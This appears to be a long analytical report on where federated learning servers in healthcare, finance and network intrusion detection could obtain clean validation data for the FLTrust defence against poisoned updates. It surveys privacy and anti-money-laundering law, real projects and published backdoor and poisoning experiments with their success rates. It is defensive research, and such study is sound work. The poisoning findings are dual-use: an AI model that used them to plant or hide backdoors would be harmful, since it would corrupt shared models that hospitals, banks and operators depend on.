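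A national health data access body lets a researcher with a permit analyse the records in a secure processing environment, which is a controlled computer system. The researcher does not receive a copy of the records and can take out only results that contain no personal data.

This could suit FLTrust, whose server uses the root dataset only to compute an update. The environment could hold the hundred scans, train the current model on them in each round and release the update, $g_0$. But the access body has to check everything that leaves, so 50 rounds would mean 50 checks. It might also refuse to release the updates, since they can leak information about the records behind them, as Gorkhali and Shrestha point out. The federation could avoid most of the checks by running the whole server inside the environment and releasing only the finished model. Every hospital would then need a connection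 to the environment to send its updates.

### Permission and willingness

HIPAA permits a hospital to release a limited data set for research but does not require it to. The hospital's ethics committee may have to approve the project, its lawyers have to negotiate the data-use agreement, and its security staff have to accept the recipient's systems. Any of them can stop the transfer, and they have reason to be cautious, because a leak would bring the hospital fines and bad publicity while a refusal would do it little harm. Federated learning is attractive partly because nobody has to approve a transfer of scans.

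Local rules can also be stricter than the law. Parampottupadam, Coşğun and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusive Federated Learning Through Compliance-Weighted Noise Allocation in Healthcare AI*, built a tool that scores how well each hospital in a federation complies with privacy and security standards. Before scoring a hospital, the tool checks for compliance with HIPAA, the GDPR or an equivalent law, documented patient consent, and encryption. Parampottupadam and colleagues describe explicit consent as a legal minimum, but HIPAA allows data to be used without it under a waiver or as a limited data set, and the GDPR's research exception can allow this too. Unless project leaders change its settings, the tool would exclude some hospitals whose data the federation could lawfully use.

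### Two real federations

Parampottupadam and colleagues cite a review of 612 studies of federated learning in healthcare, only 32 of which involved a real clinical application. Evidence about the servers in working medical federations therefore comes from a small number of projects.

*Federated Learning for Predicting Clinical Outcomes in Patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and colleagues, 2021) describes EXAM, a project involving 20 institutions worldwide and led by Mass General Brigham and the chip-maker NVIDIA. Its model used chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a patient would need. The server combined the model's parameters and held no patient records. Each institution validated the model on its own patients, and the researchers then tested it at hospitals that had not taken part in the training.

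Those outside hospitals had recent cases with known outcomes, and the clients did not control them, so their data met the requirements for a root dataset. The project used those cases for the final test. To use them as a root dataset, it would have needed one of the hospitals to share its records with the server or compute an update for the server in every round.

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on scans. In *Federated Learning Enables Big Data for Rare Cancer Boundary Detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) report that 71 sites on six continents contributed data from 6,314 patients. The University of Pennsylvania ran the server, and each site set aside some of its own scans for validation.

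The organisers also had 231 public cases in which experts had already outlined the tumours, and they used them to train a starting model. These cases were of the right disease and numbered more than twice FLTrust's default number of examples. FeTS could therefore have given its server a root dataset without asking any hospital for a scan.

It is less clear whether the dataset would have been good enough to serve as a reference. The federated model was 33% better than the starting model, which was trained on the 231 cases, at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target, and 23% better at outlining its full extent. The 231 cases therefore evidently left out much of what occurs at the 71 sites. But FLTrust's root examples worked as a reference even though a model trained only on them was poor. Nobody has published a test of whether the FeTS cases would work too.

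### Scanners, labels and rare diseases

If a hospital released a hundred scans, they would show only its own patients on its own machines. Karami and colleagues list differences in scanner strength, imaging protocol, patient demographics and stage of disease. Gorkhali and Shrestha give the example of a children's hospital, a rural clinic and a large city hospital, which differ in their patients, equipment and case documentation.

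Differences in how hospitals record data can look like an attack. Each hospital converts its own records into the format the model expects, and Gorkhali and Shrestha warn that if one hospital maps a field differently, the shared model may receive inconsistent updates. For example, laboratories in some countries report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, while those in others use micromoles per litre, which gives a number about 88 times as large. If the root dataset uses one unit and a client forgets to convert from the other, the client's update may point away from $g_0$. It would be correct to give that client less weight, but the server could not distinguish the mistake from sabotage.

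Clinicians have to label the root dataset. A radiologist could probably sort a hundred scans into "tumour" and "clear" in a day or two, but outlining each tumour in three dimensions, as FeTS required, takes far longer. For some diseases the correct label depends on a biopsy, so the clinician needs access to the rest of the patient's file, which makes the data harder to share.

Small samples miss rare conditions just as they miss rare frauds. Karami and colleagues report that the least common of the four dementia grades in their OASIS data makes up about 5% of scans, so a random sample of 100 would contain about five examples. A rarer condition might not appear at all. The operator could ask for rare cases, but these are also the hardest to anonymise. If only three people in a region have a disease, a patient could still be identified after their name is removed.

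### Where else the server could get its scans

The table compares four possible sources against the requirements for a root dataset.

| Source | Free of tampering | Correctly labelled | Representative | Current | Outside the clients' control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, de-identified collection | Usually | Varies | Doubtful | No | Usually |
| Scans that patients donate | Usually | If clinicians label them | Doubtful | If recruitment continues | Only if the server recruits patients itself |
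| One hospital acting as server | If that hospital is secure | Usually | No | Yes | No, if it is also a client |
| Secure processing environment, from 2029 | Usually | As good as the hospitals' records | Probably | Probably | Only partly |

Public collections avoid almost all the legal work. Their main weakness is age, because they stay the same while hospitals replace scanners and change treatments. Labels can also be a problem, as in ChestX-ray14, where software extracted the labels for more than 112,000 X-rays from radiologists' reports. Public collections are also no use to a defence that depends on secret examples.

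Experiments can make public data look more suitable than it is. In the system that Parampottupadam and colleagues tested, the server holds a dataset, which it uses to add privacy-protecting noise and not to detect poisoning. In each of two experiments, they divided a public collection into 16 parts and gave one to the server. This part contained about 366 chest X-rays in one experiment and 49 breast ultrasounds in the other, and they gave it the same mix of diagnoses as the whole collection. A real server could not ensure this match, because it would be choosing from a different collection and would not know the hospitals' mix.

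Donation has a clear legal basis because patients consent. But people who volunteer their scans are not a random sample of patients, and those who were too ill to be asked will be missing. Under the GDPR, donors can also withdraw their consent, so the dataset may shrink over time. If the server's operator recruits donors through the member hospitals, it depends on those hospitals to pass on a fair selection.

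If one hospital acts as the server, its scans can stay in the building and its own clinicians can label them, though it still needs a legal ground to use them for research. Karami and colleagues assume a server of roughly this kind, run by a trusted institution that is subject to audits. However, $g_0$ then reflects one hospital's patients and scanners, and clients that resemble it get higher trust scores. If the hospital also contributes updates, an intruder there can poison both the update and the reference. The federation could bar the hospital from contributing, but a federation of ten equally large hospitals would then lose a tenth of its training data.

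A secure processing environment could draw on records from a whole country, so it would probably be the most representative source. But those records come from hospitals, including the federation's own members. If a hospital's archive contained altered labels, they could affect both its updates and the root dataset, although other hospitals' records would dilute the effect on the dataset.

### A backdoor that ordinary validation would miss

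A federation without a root dataset can still have hospitals validate the model on their own patients' data, as EXAM and FeTS did. That would catch a general drop in the model's performance. It may not catch a backdoor, as an experiment in *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates.

Fime and colleagues simulated a federation of five hospitals with public medical images, and gave each a different dominant diagnosis to imitate real differences between sites. The hospitals kept CLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, fixed and trained a classifier on top of it. Fime and colleagues then planted a backdoor at three strengths. The table compares plain averaging (FedAvg) with FedProx, a variant that discourages each client from moving far from the shared model. All figures are percentages, and ranges cover the three backdoor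 strengths.

| Images | Method | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | FedAvg | 85 | 19 | 100 |
| Colorectal tissue | FedProx | 75 | 76 | 51–56 |
| Kidney cells | FedAvg | 59 | 32 | 100 |
| Kidney cells | FedProx | 46 | 43–45 | 100 |
| Organs on CT scans | FedAvg | 90 | 33 | 71 |
| Organs on CT scans | FedProx | 76 | 61–65 | 41–50 |

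The FedAvg results look the most alarming, but this failure would be the easiest to notice, and any hospital that tried the model would reject it. Accuracy on the colorectal images fell from 85% to 19%, which suggests that the model was assigning nearly every image to the same class. If that class happened to be the attacker's target, images with the trigger would also count as successful attacks.

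The result for FedProx on the colorectal images is more worrying. Accuracy was about 76% after the attack, no lower than before, yet the trigger worked more than half the time. Neither a hospital validating this model on ordinary slides nor a server counting its mistakes on a hundred clean slides would detect the backdoor. FLTrust withstood a backdoor in its own tests, but Fime and colleagues did not test it or any other server-side defence.

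The exact percentages deserve some caution. Fime and colleagues do not state what the trigger was or how many of the five clients planted it. They also tested a third method, FedPer, in which each hospital keeps its final layer to itself. CLIP was fixed, so training changed only that layer, and a backdoor should have had no way to spread between hospitals. Yet the reported success rate on kidney cells was 100%, which may partly reflect how the experiment measured success.

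### Investigating an attack

All the images in that experiment were public, which is normal for this research. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security and privacy risks in healthcare AI, notes that most healthcare datasets are private and that studies of attacks have to use public ones. The secrecy that leaves a server without a root dataset also makes it hard to test how well a defence would work on real hospital records.

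Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* that HIPAA and the GDPR can unintentionally protect attackers by restricting the analyses that would reveal poisoning. This is more convincing for a federation than for a single hospital. A hospital that suspects someone has changed its labels can usually check its own records, since HIPAA lets it use them for purposes such as quality control. But poisoning may become visible only when an investigator compares records from several hospitals, for example to see whether one labels similar tumours differently from the rest. The investigator needs the same permissions that a server needs to collect a root dataset, but must get them after an attack, when the suspected hospital has less reason to cooperate.

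Alruwaili and Moulahi, by contrast, think healthcare systems under HIPAA and the GDPR need a full record of updates, of clients' behaviour and of what the defences did, so they log a digital fingerprint of every update on a blockchain. An investigator could use this log to prove which update a hospital sent, but someone would still have to look at the scans behind it to find out whether they were labelled correctly.

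## Finance: secrecy, competition and labels that arrive late

A bank has far more records than a hospital, but it often does not know which payments were criminal, whereas a hospital's scans usually come with a diagnosis. When a bank does suspect a payment, the law may forbid it to disclose the suspicion. To build a root dataset, a federation of banks must get real transactions to the server and also find out which of them are clean.

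A clean validation dataset is harder to build for money laundering than for fraud. Fraud victims usually complain sooner or later. Money launderers move the proceeds of crime through accounts to hide their origin, and nobody involved has a reason to complain. The secrecy rules are also stricter for laundering.

### What a bank may tell the server

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on customers' financial data, generally requires a bank to notify customers and let them opt out before it gives their personal information to an unrelated company, but it makes an exception for preventing fraud. *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) cites the Act and national rules on bank secrecy and calls pooling records "rarely an option", which is too broad for fraud. Other countries can be stricter. In Switzerland, a bank employee who reveals customer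 data without authority commits a crime. European banks also need a legal ground under the GDPR, as hospitals do.

Banks must report suspected money laundering to a government office called a financial intelligence unit (FIU). A US bank may not disclose such a report, or anything that would reveal its existence. In the EU, Regulation 2024/1624 will set common rules. It entered into force on 9 July 2024 and applies from 10 July 2027 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024), with two more years for a few types of business.

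Article 73 of the regulation, in the adopted text from the Council of the EU, forbids a bank to tell the customer or any other third person that it has reported a transaction, because this could tip off a suspect. The ban also covers the fact that the bank has assessed a transaction for suspicion. On that wording, the label "investigated and found harmless" is as confidential as the label "reported", even though payments that an analyst has checked and cleared are the closest thing a bank has to clean examples.

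The article has exceptions. Companies in the same group may tell each other, and so may two banks involved in the same transaction. A server that works for a dozen unrelated banks would rarely fit either exception.

### What banks may tell one another

Both the US and the EU let banks share some information to fight money laundering. In the US, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets financial institutions that register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, exchange information about people and activities they suspect of laundering or terrorist financing. Sharing is voluntary, and the law shields institutions from liability if they follow its conditions. Bank of Cyprus' *EU Article 75* describes Section 314(b) as a simpler gateway than the one the EU has now created. But a bank still may not reveal that it filed a suspicious activity report, and Section 314(b) covers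 suspicious activity, whereas a root dataset also needs ordinary payments.

Article 75 of the EU regulation allows banks and other regulated firms to form "partnerships for information sharing". The table lists conditions from Articles 75 to 77 and their likely effect on a root dataset.

| Condition | Effect on a root dataset |
|---|---|
| Members may share information only on higher-risk customers, customers in listed situations that need extra checks, and customers whose risk a bank is still working out | It would contain no payments by ordinary customers |
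| The FIU that received a report must agree before members share information about it | A public authority decides which "suspicious" labels reach the server |
| Sharing must be strictly necessary for checking customers or reporting suspicions | The banks would have to argue that screening one another's model updates meets this test |
| Members may not pass the information on, apart from a few exceptions | The server could not lend the dataset to another federation |
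| Banks may not use the data for commercial purposes | The same examples could not protect a credit-risk model |
| Banks must normally delete personal data five years after a customer leaves or makes a one-off payment | The server could not keep a permanent library of old cases |

The first condition causes the most serious problem. Many payments by higher-risk customers are legitimate, so the dataset could contain both classes, but the legitimate payments would come from an unusual set of customers. Staff could add invented payments by ordinary customers, but if most of the legitimate examples were invented and all the suspicious ones were real, the server's model might learn to tell invented payments from real ones.

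A consortium planning now also has to guess how regulators will interpret Article 75. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is writing guidelines on it with the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, and the two bodies plan to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027. Members may share information generated by machine learning only if people adequately oversaw the process. Article 75 does not specify whether a model update counts as such information, but the guidelines could.

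### The Dutch banks' joint monitoring

The regulation has already affected one pooled system. Five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to search their combined payments for money laundering that no single bank could see. The banks sent TMNL their data, so it was not a federated system, but a server could have drawn a root dataset from a pool like that.

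At first, TMNL replaced names with codes and monitored only corporate customers, according to PONT Data & Privacy's *This means new European law for 'progressive' money laundering approach* (2024). Dutch law also barred banks from outsourcing their monitoring, so each bank had to keep its own. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reported in 2020 that the government was proposing a bill that would have lifted this ban and let TMNL screen payments by private individuals.

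In October 2022 the Dutch data protection authority said the bill amounted to a "banking dragnet" (IAPP, *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'*, 2022). The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, called the monitoring massive and unprecedented, according to a ministry note published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate.

The outcome then depended on the EU regulation. The Dutch government wanted it to let each country permit wider sharing. In answers published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official-publications site, the finance minister acknowledged that the Netherlands was the only member state that expressly wanted to keep that option. The negotiators dropped it. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*, joint monitoring would remain possible only for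 higher-risk customers and those whose risk was still unclear. O'Donoghue (2024) reported in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down because they judged its model incompatible with the regulation. The regulation would not apply for another three years, and the banks planned to explore a model that would comply.

Article 75 makes no exception for small samples, such as a root dataset of a hundred payments, even though the critics objected mainly to the scale of the monitoring. Replacing names with codes did not save TMNL either. A consortium could still try to anonymise a few ordinary payments so thoroughly that they were no longer personal data. But amounts, dates and counterparties can identify a customer even without a name, and a fraud model needs much of that detail.

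### Rivals as data suppliers

Banks also have commercial reasons to withhold records that they could lawfully share. A competitor can learn who a bank's customers are and what they buy from a sample of its payments, and which tricks got past its controls from a sample of its frauds.

Even the fraud rate at each bank is sensitive. Whoever assembles a representative root dataset for FLTrust needs to know that rate, but the company in Kuo and colleagues' example withheld it from its own partner.

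Ten banks could each supply ten examples for a shared reference dataset. No bank would reveal much, and a neutral company could hold the dataset. But a malicious bank would then control a tenth of the dataset as well as a tenth of the updates, and it could choose its ten examples after studying how the defence works.

### When a label can be trusted

Even if the server has the transactions, it needs labels showing which were criminal. Banks have several kinds of evidence for this, but none is both quick and conclusive.

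| Evidence | When it arrives | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A customer disputes a payment | Often weeks later | Some customers dispute payments they really made |
| A bank reports a suspicion | After the bank's own review | Whether there was a crime |
| A court convicts someone | Years later, if ever | Little, but few cases get this far |
| Nobody flags the payment | At once | Whether anyone would have noticed |

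EU payment law gives customers up to 13 months to report a payment they did not authorise. If a server waited until that period ended, its labels would be fairly reliable, but every example would be more than a year old. Using last week's payments instead would mislabel some frauds as legitimate. Criminals change their methods in response to detection, so the delay matters more than it would for scans of tumours. Some victims never report the fraud, for instance because they sent the money themselves and still believe the story they were told.

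Unflagged payments may be good enough for the legitimate half of a small root dataset, even though some are unnoticed frauds. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and the bank eventually learns of 60% of these frauds. Out of a million payments, 400 frauds then remain among the 999,400 that nobody has flagged. If the server picks 100 unflagged payments at random, the chance that any of them is a fraud is only about 4%.

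The fraudulent half is harder because its examples can come only from detected frauds, and undetected ones probably differ from them systematically. A bank that trains on a newly discovered type of fraud could therefore lose influence under FLTrust, just as it could if the root dataset were out of date.

With laundering, even the size of the gap is unknown. Article 69 of the EU regulation requires a report when a bank "knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect" that funds come from crime, so a report is evidence of what the bank thought. The threshold for reporting has also varied between countries. Loyens & Loeff note that the Dutch system deliberately sets a low one, asking for reports of "unusual" transactions to spare banks a deeper investigation. The same payment could therefore be labelled "reported" at a Dutch bank and left unlabelled at a bank elsewhere. A server that treated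 reports as proof of laundering would reward clients for following the same reporting practices as the sources of its validation data.

Banks could correct their labels if the authorities told them what became of each report. That feedback is weak in the Netherlands. An investigation covering 2019 to 2024, published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, found that the Dutch Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) did not know which reports nobody had looked at and did not examine the quality of reports. According to a government progress note from the Eerste Kamer, the banks and the FIU were still exploring what feedback they may share.

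### A network that already carries the payments

Swift is an obvious counterexample to the claim that no server can hold real transactions. It is a member-owned cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 banks and other institutions, so the messages already pass through its systems. They are current, they come from the whole membership, and no single bank controls the collection. Swift should therefore be better placed than any other operator in finance to assemble a root dataset.

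Swift has led a federated-learning trial, but it did not use those messages. Swift (2025) reports experiments with 13 financial institutions. In one, the participants trained a model to spot anomalous payments, using ten million artificial transactions. The model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), of Swift's technology partner Google Cloud, had announced beforehand that the test environment would use synthetic data. Swift said in September 2025 that it intended to recruit more participants before a second phase with real transactions.

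Using artificial data avoided the two most important difficulties here, customer privacy and unreliable or late labels. The labels were correct and immediate because whoever generates a payment can decide whether it is fraudulent. Swift also does not describe any participant that tried to poison the model. The result supports the case for collaboration between banks, but it does not show whether the operator could check their updates against real payments.

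Central banks have also relied on simulated transactions. Project Hertha, which the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England reported on in 2025, used them to examine how well the operator of a payment system could detect criminal accounts from the payments it handles.

Swift could perhaps use its real messages as a reference for an anomaly detector, if its members agreed and it had a legal basis. Such a model learns mainly what normal payments look like, and the arithmetic above suggests that a small random sample of unflagged payments would be nearly clean. This is probably the best prospect for a root dataset in finance.

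A model that classifies payments as fraudulent or legitimate would need more than the payment messages, because they do not record whether the customer later complained. The banks would have to supply this information, and a malicious bank could lie. The operator could reduce this risk by accepting a label only when the sending and receiving banks both confirm it. A single malicious bank could then block labels on payments it sent or received, but could not invent them.

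The network also has only part of the data a bank has. To compute its own update, the server must give the model the same kinds of input as the clients do. Payment messages are not enough if the banks' model uses the age of an account, the customer's past spending or the device used to log in. The banks could restrict the model to fields in the message, but this would make it somewhat less accurate.

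Finally, the design of the Swift system appears to rule out FLTrust even if the server had a perfect dataset. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* describes banks submitting their results for secure aggregation, which would prevent the server from seeing the individual updates that FLTrust has to judge.

### An experiment on invented records

Nayak does not use a root dataset. In a single remark about FLTrust, he calls a clean dataset at the server "not always realistic in regulated cross-institutional settings", but he does not test this claim or include FLTrust in his comparison. His study is more useful as an indication of what a federation of banks might lose by relying on something other than a root dataset.

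Nayak generated 12,000 synthetic cases because real records were not available for open research in the necessary quantity. Each case had 24 features, and about 30% of the cases belonged to the minority class, which represents fraud or high clinical risk. He divided the training cases among 20 simulated institutions so that the share of minority cases varied among them. Five institutions were malicious. Each computed an honest update, reversed its direction and doubled its length.

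In this defence, each client caps the length of its update and adds random noise for privacy. For each parameter, the server then discards the six highest and six lowest of the 20 values and averages the other eight, a rule called the trimmed mean. The table shows the results after 60 rounds. The F1-score combines the share of minority cases that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It ranges from 0 for a model that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect model.

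| Version | Accuracy | F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Plain averaging, attacked | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Noise only, attacked | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean only, attacked | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean and noise, attacked | 0.651 | 0.119 |

The combined defence's F1-score was 0.119, which is very poor, although Nayak correctly emphasises that it is about four times that of plain averaging. A model that labelled every case legitimate would be right about 70% of the time on these data, compared with 65% for the combined defence. The trimmed mean without noise did much better, but its F1-score was still almost 50% lower than the model's score without an attack.

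The attack was also simple, with malicious clients reversing and doubling their updates. If the honest updates are similar, plain averaging over 15 honest and five malicious clients still moves the model in the right direction, but only a quarter as far as it would with honest clients alone ((15 − 5 × 2)/20). With seven malicious clients, the total becomes slightly negative ((13 − 7 × 2)/20) and the model moves backwards. This fits Nayak's finding that the accuracy of plain averaging fell to 0.32 when 35% of clients were malicious. The trimmed mean declined more gradually and broke down when about 30% of clients were malicious, the same share it discards at each end.

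FLTrust rejects reversed updates more easily than any other kind, so a root dataset might have helped a lot in this experiment. Nayak generated all the data himself and could have given the server a root dataset.

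## Intrusion detection: why clean network traffic is hard to obtain

A clean root dataset is hard to collect for intrusion detection, as it is for healthcare and finance, even though a security team can attack its own machines with known tools and record which connections were hostile. The dataset also needs ordinary traffic, which is hard to collect partly because of privacy and partly because nobody can be certain that it contains no attack. Traffic that is ordinary on one network can also look odd on another, and no stored dataset contains attacks invented after it was collected.

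Most detectors in this research classify flows rather than reading messages. A flow is a summary of one connection between two machines, with figures such as its duration, the number of packets and the pauses between them. CICFlowMeter, a program that many researchers use, computes about 80 such figures per flow. A root dataset for FLTrust would be a list of flows, each labelled as benign or as a type of attack.

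### What an operator may hand over

The European Union's ePrivacy Directive (*Directive 2002/58/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2002) protects traffic data as well as the content of messages. It defines traffic data as any data processed to convey a communication or to bill for it, which covers most of what a flow record contains. Member states must prohibit anyone but the users from storing or monitoring such data without the users' consent, unless national law authorises it. A provider must erase or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them to transmit the communication, with exceptions for billing and for some services the customer has agreed to.

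The directive also allows only people acting under the provider's authority to process traffic data, and only if they handle tasks such as billing, traffic management or fraud detection. The list does not include intrusion detection, although a separate article requires providers to keep their services secure. A provider could reasonably argue that this duty covers monitoring its own network for attacks, but it would have a weaker argument for sending customers' flows to a server that another organisation runs for a dozen providers.

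These rules apply to services that are open to the public. A factory that monitors its internal network is largely outside them, but the GDPR may still apply because flow records contain IP addresses. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Breyer* that even an IP address that changes between sessions can be personal data if a website operator has legal means of having the user identified. The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, so the factory may have a legal ground for sharing what security strictly requires. The law probably restricts data sharing from private networks less than bank secrecy restricts it for banks.

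The operator could also remove the addresses. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, by Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, recommends training without addresses and timestamps anyway, because a model can otherwise learn which machine attacked in a particular dataset instead of what an attack looks like. The remaining durations and packet counts reveal much less about people. But without addresses and times, nobody can check the labels afterwards. Engelen and colleagues could audit a public dataset only because its makers had published the original packet captures.

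Operators have their own reasons not to share traffic. Mármol Campos, Fernández Saura and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Things*, warn that an attacker could infer people's daily habits from the traffic of devices such as wearables, and that sharing traffic with third parties can also be a problem for companies. A company's flows, with their addresses and port numbers, show how its network is laid out, including which machine holds the database and which outdated services are still running. Flows from successful attacks also show where its defences are weak.

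### Benign as far as anyone knows

A week of recorded traffic that raised no alarms may still contain attacks that the operator's current detector missed. An intruder who is copying files has good reason to stay hidden, and the victim may never find out. The operator can label the attacks it staged itself, but it cannot certify that the rest of the traffic is harmless.

As with unflagged payments, a small sample still has a good chance of being clean. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) provides realistic numbers for DNS beaconing, a hidden attack in which malware contacts its controller through small, regular lookups of internet addresses. In recordings made for this attack, 1,611 of 1,072,347 flows (0.15%) were beacons. If an operator had recorded that traffic without knowing about the malware and labelled it all benign, a random sample of 100 flows would have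 about a 14% chance of including a beacon, and a sample of 1,024 would have a 79% chance.

A single mislabelled beacon among 1,024 flows would hardly change the direction of the server's update, $g_0$. The other 86% of small samples contain no beacon, so they are clean but give the server no evidence that beacons are hostile.

Deliberate poisoning needs very few examples. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a non-federated detector by altering as little as 0.001% of its training data, or one flow in 100,000. Triggers that changed timing, such as the total time between packets, needed the least poisoned data. The detector's performance on clean flows barely changed.

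Spelter and colleagues' remedy has the same weakness as a root dataset. It compares the suspect detector with a reference model that learned benign behaviour from a small, curated set of flows "for which integrity can be assumed". They do not explain how an operator would establish that integrity after an intruder had tampered with the operator's data.

### Ordinary traffic on another network

Clients in one federation can differ in both their normal traffic and the attacks they face. A university may send terabytes of backups to an outside data centre every night, but at a dental practice the same traffic would suggest that someone was stealing patient files. *VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that monitors industrial control traffic and mostly encounters ransomware and backdoors, while a gateway in the same federation mostly encounters attempts to overload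 it. According to *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system* (Thein, Shiraishi and Morii, 2024), some clients may have only attack traffic and others only normal traffic.

Researchers can measure how much such differences matter by training a detector on one network's data and testing it on another's. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) did this with two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. The best detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 95.08% of flows correctly when trained and tested on UNSW-NB15, and 99.79% when trained and tested on ToN-IoT. Its accuracy was below 40% when it was trained on either dataset and tested on the other.

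Other studies have found similar results. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites one in which four detectors fell from near-perfect accuracy on one company network's data to chance level on three variants of it. In another study, detectors trained on one industrial dataset lost up to 30 percentage points of macro-F1 on a second. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1-scores for each class, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one.

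Some of these losses come from the way researchers built the datasets. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) compares UNSW-NB15 with CSE-CIC-IDS2018, another public dataset, and finds almost no overlap between their attack labels. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 also includes flows with more packets and bytes than UNSW-NB15's number formats can hold. A server would have the same problem if its root dataset came from one of them and its clients used the other's categories.

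None of these studies tested a dataset from another network as a reference for judging updates. A dataset that trains a poor model can still be a useful reference, as FLTrust's 100 digits were, but they came from the same source as the clients' data. A detector that misclassifies more than 60% of another network's flows has learned many patterns that don't hold on that network, so its updates are a doubtful basis for judging which clients there are honest.

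### Attacks that nobody has recorded

CICIDS2017 is one of the most popular public datasets of network traffic. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released it in 2017 and, according to Engelen and colleagues, chose its attacks from a 2016 McAfee report on the most common ones. Researchers were still testing defences on it in autumn 2026. A server that used it as a root dataset would evaluate its clients against a ten-year-old selection of attacks.

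A newer dataset would also become outdated. Companies join a federation for intrusion detection partly so that all of them can learn from the first one hit by a new attack. As with new types of fraud, FLTrust could give that company's update less weight. We don't know how often this would happen, because the update also reflects the company's ordinary traffic, which may keep the update close to $g_0$.

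Operators have an advantage over banks, whose fraud labels arrive late. Once researchers publish a new attack, a security team can reproduce it in a laboratory and add the flows to the dataset within days.

### How many flows a sample needs

Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, report that 96% of flows in NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, a version of UNSW-NB15, are benign. A random sample of 100 flows would therefore contain about four attacks, and a typical sample would miss at least five of the dataset's nine attack types. The sample would have the right mix of classes for FLTrust, but it would give the server only about four examples of attacks.

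For a rarer attack, let $p$ be its share of all flows. The chance that $n$ random flows include at least one example is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the attack makes up 0.1% of traffic, $n$ has to be about 3,000 for this chance to reach 95%. One example is not much to judge clients by, so the table also shows how many flows the server needs for a 95% chance of ten examples, the number per class that gave considerable protection in Valadi and colleagues' tests.

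| Share of traffic | Flows needed for at least one example | Flows needed for at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 157,000 |

It is realistic for malicious flows to make up around 0.1% of traffic. Besides the beacons, the recordings in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* include an attack that injects false messages into MQTT, a protocol for small devices. The attack makes up 0.12% of the flows in its recording. Attacks are probably even rarer in live networks. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) points out that training datasets contain a higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. About 13% of flows in UNSW-NB15 are malicious, and about 20% in CICIDS2017.

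The calculation also assumes that each flow is an independent draw, but attacks come in bursts. An attempt to overload a website can produce a hundred thousand nearly identical flows in an hour, while a break-in may produce a dozen in a year. An operator that recorded 3,000 consecutive flows could easily get only benign traffic or only flows from a single attack.

Somebody also has to label the flows. Even an expert cannot tell a flow's class from its row of 80 numbers, and would have to check the packets, the machines' logs and perhaps ask the person who used the machine. Doing this for 3,000 flows is a lot of work to find about three examples of an attack. The operator could instead add attacks that its existing detector finds, but, as with fraud, the dataset would lack the attacks that the detector misses.

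### Public datasets and their labels

The makers of public datasets solved the labelling problem by generating both the normal traffic and the attacks themselves. For CICIDS2017, they built a network, used software agents to imitate office workers and ran attack tools from separate machines at set times. *ST-GAT* (2026) describes its larger successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, as having 50 attacking machines, a victim organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers, ten days of traffic and more than 16 million flows. Any server can download these datasets without requesting data from clients.

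The labels were unreliable. All traffic between an attacker's machine and a victim's during the scheduled hours counted as an attack, whatever it contained. Engelen and colleagues found that many of the "web attack" flows carried no data from the attacker and so contained no attack. They also found that one tool for overloading websites was outdated and closed the connections it should have held open.

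A programming error in CICFlowMeter did more damage. A connection ends when both sides have signalled that they are finished, but the tool stopped recording at the first signal and treated the leftover packets as a new flow. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset, and each inherited the label of the connection it came from. A server that drew 100 random flows would get about 26 fragments with almost no information in them, some labelled as attacks. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the dataset. They found the same kind of fragment in CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

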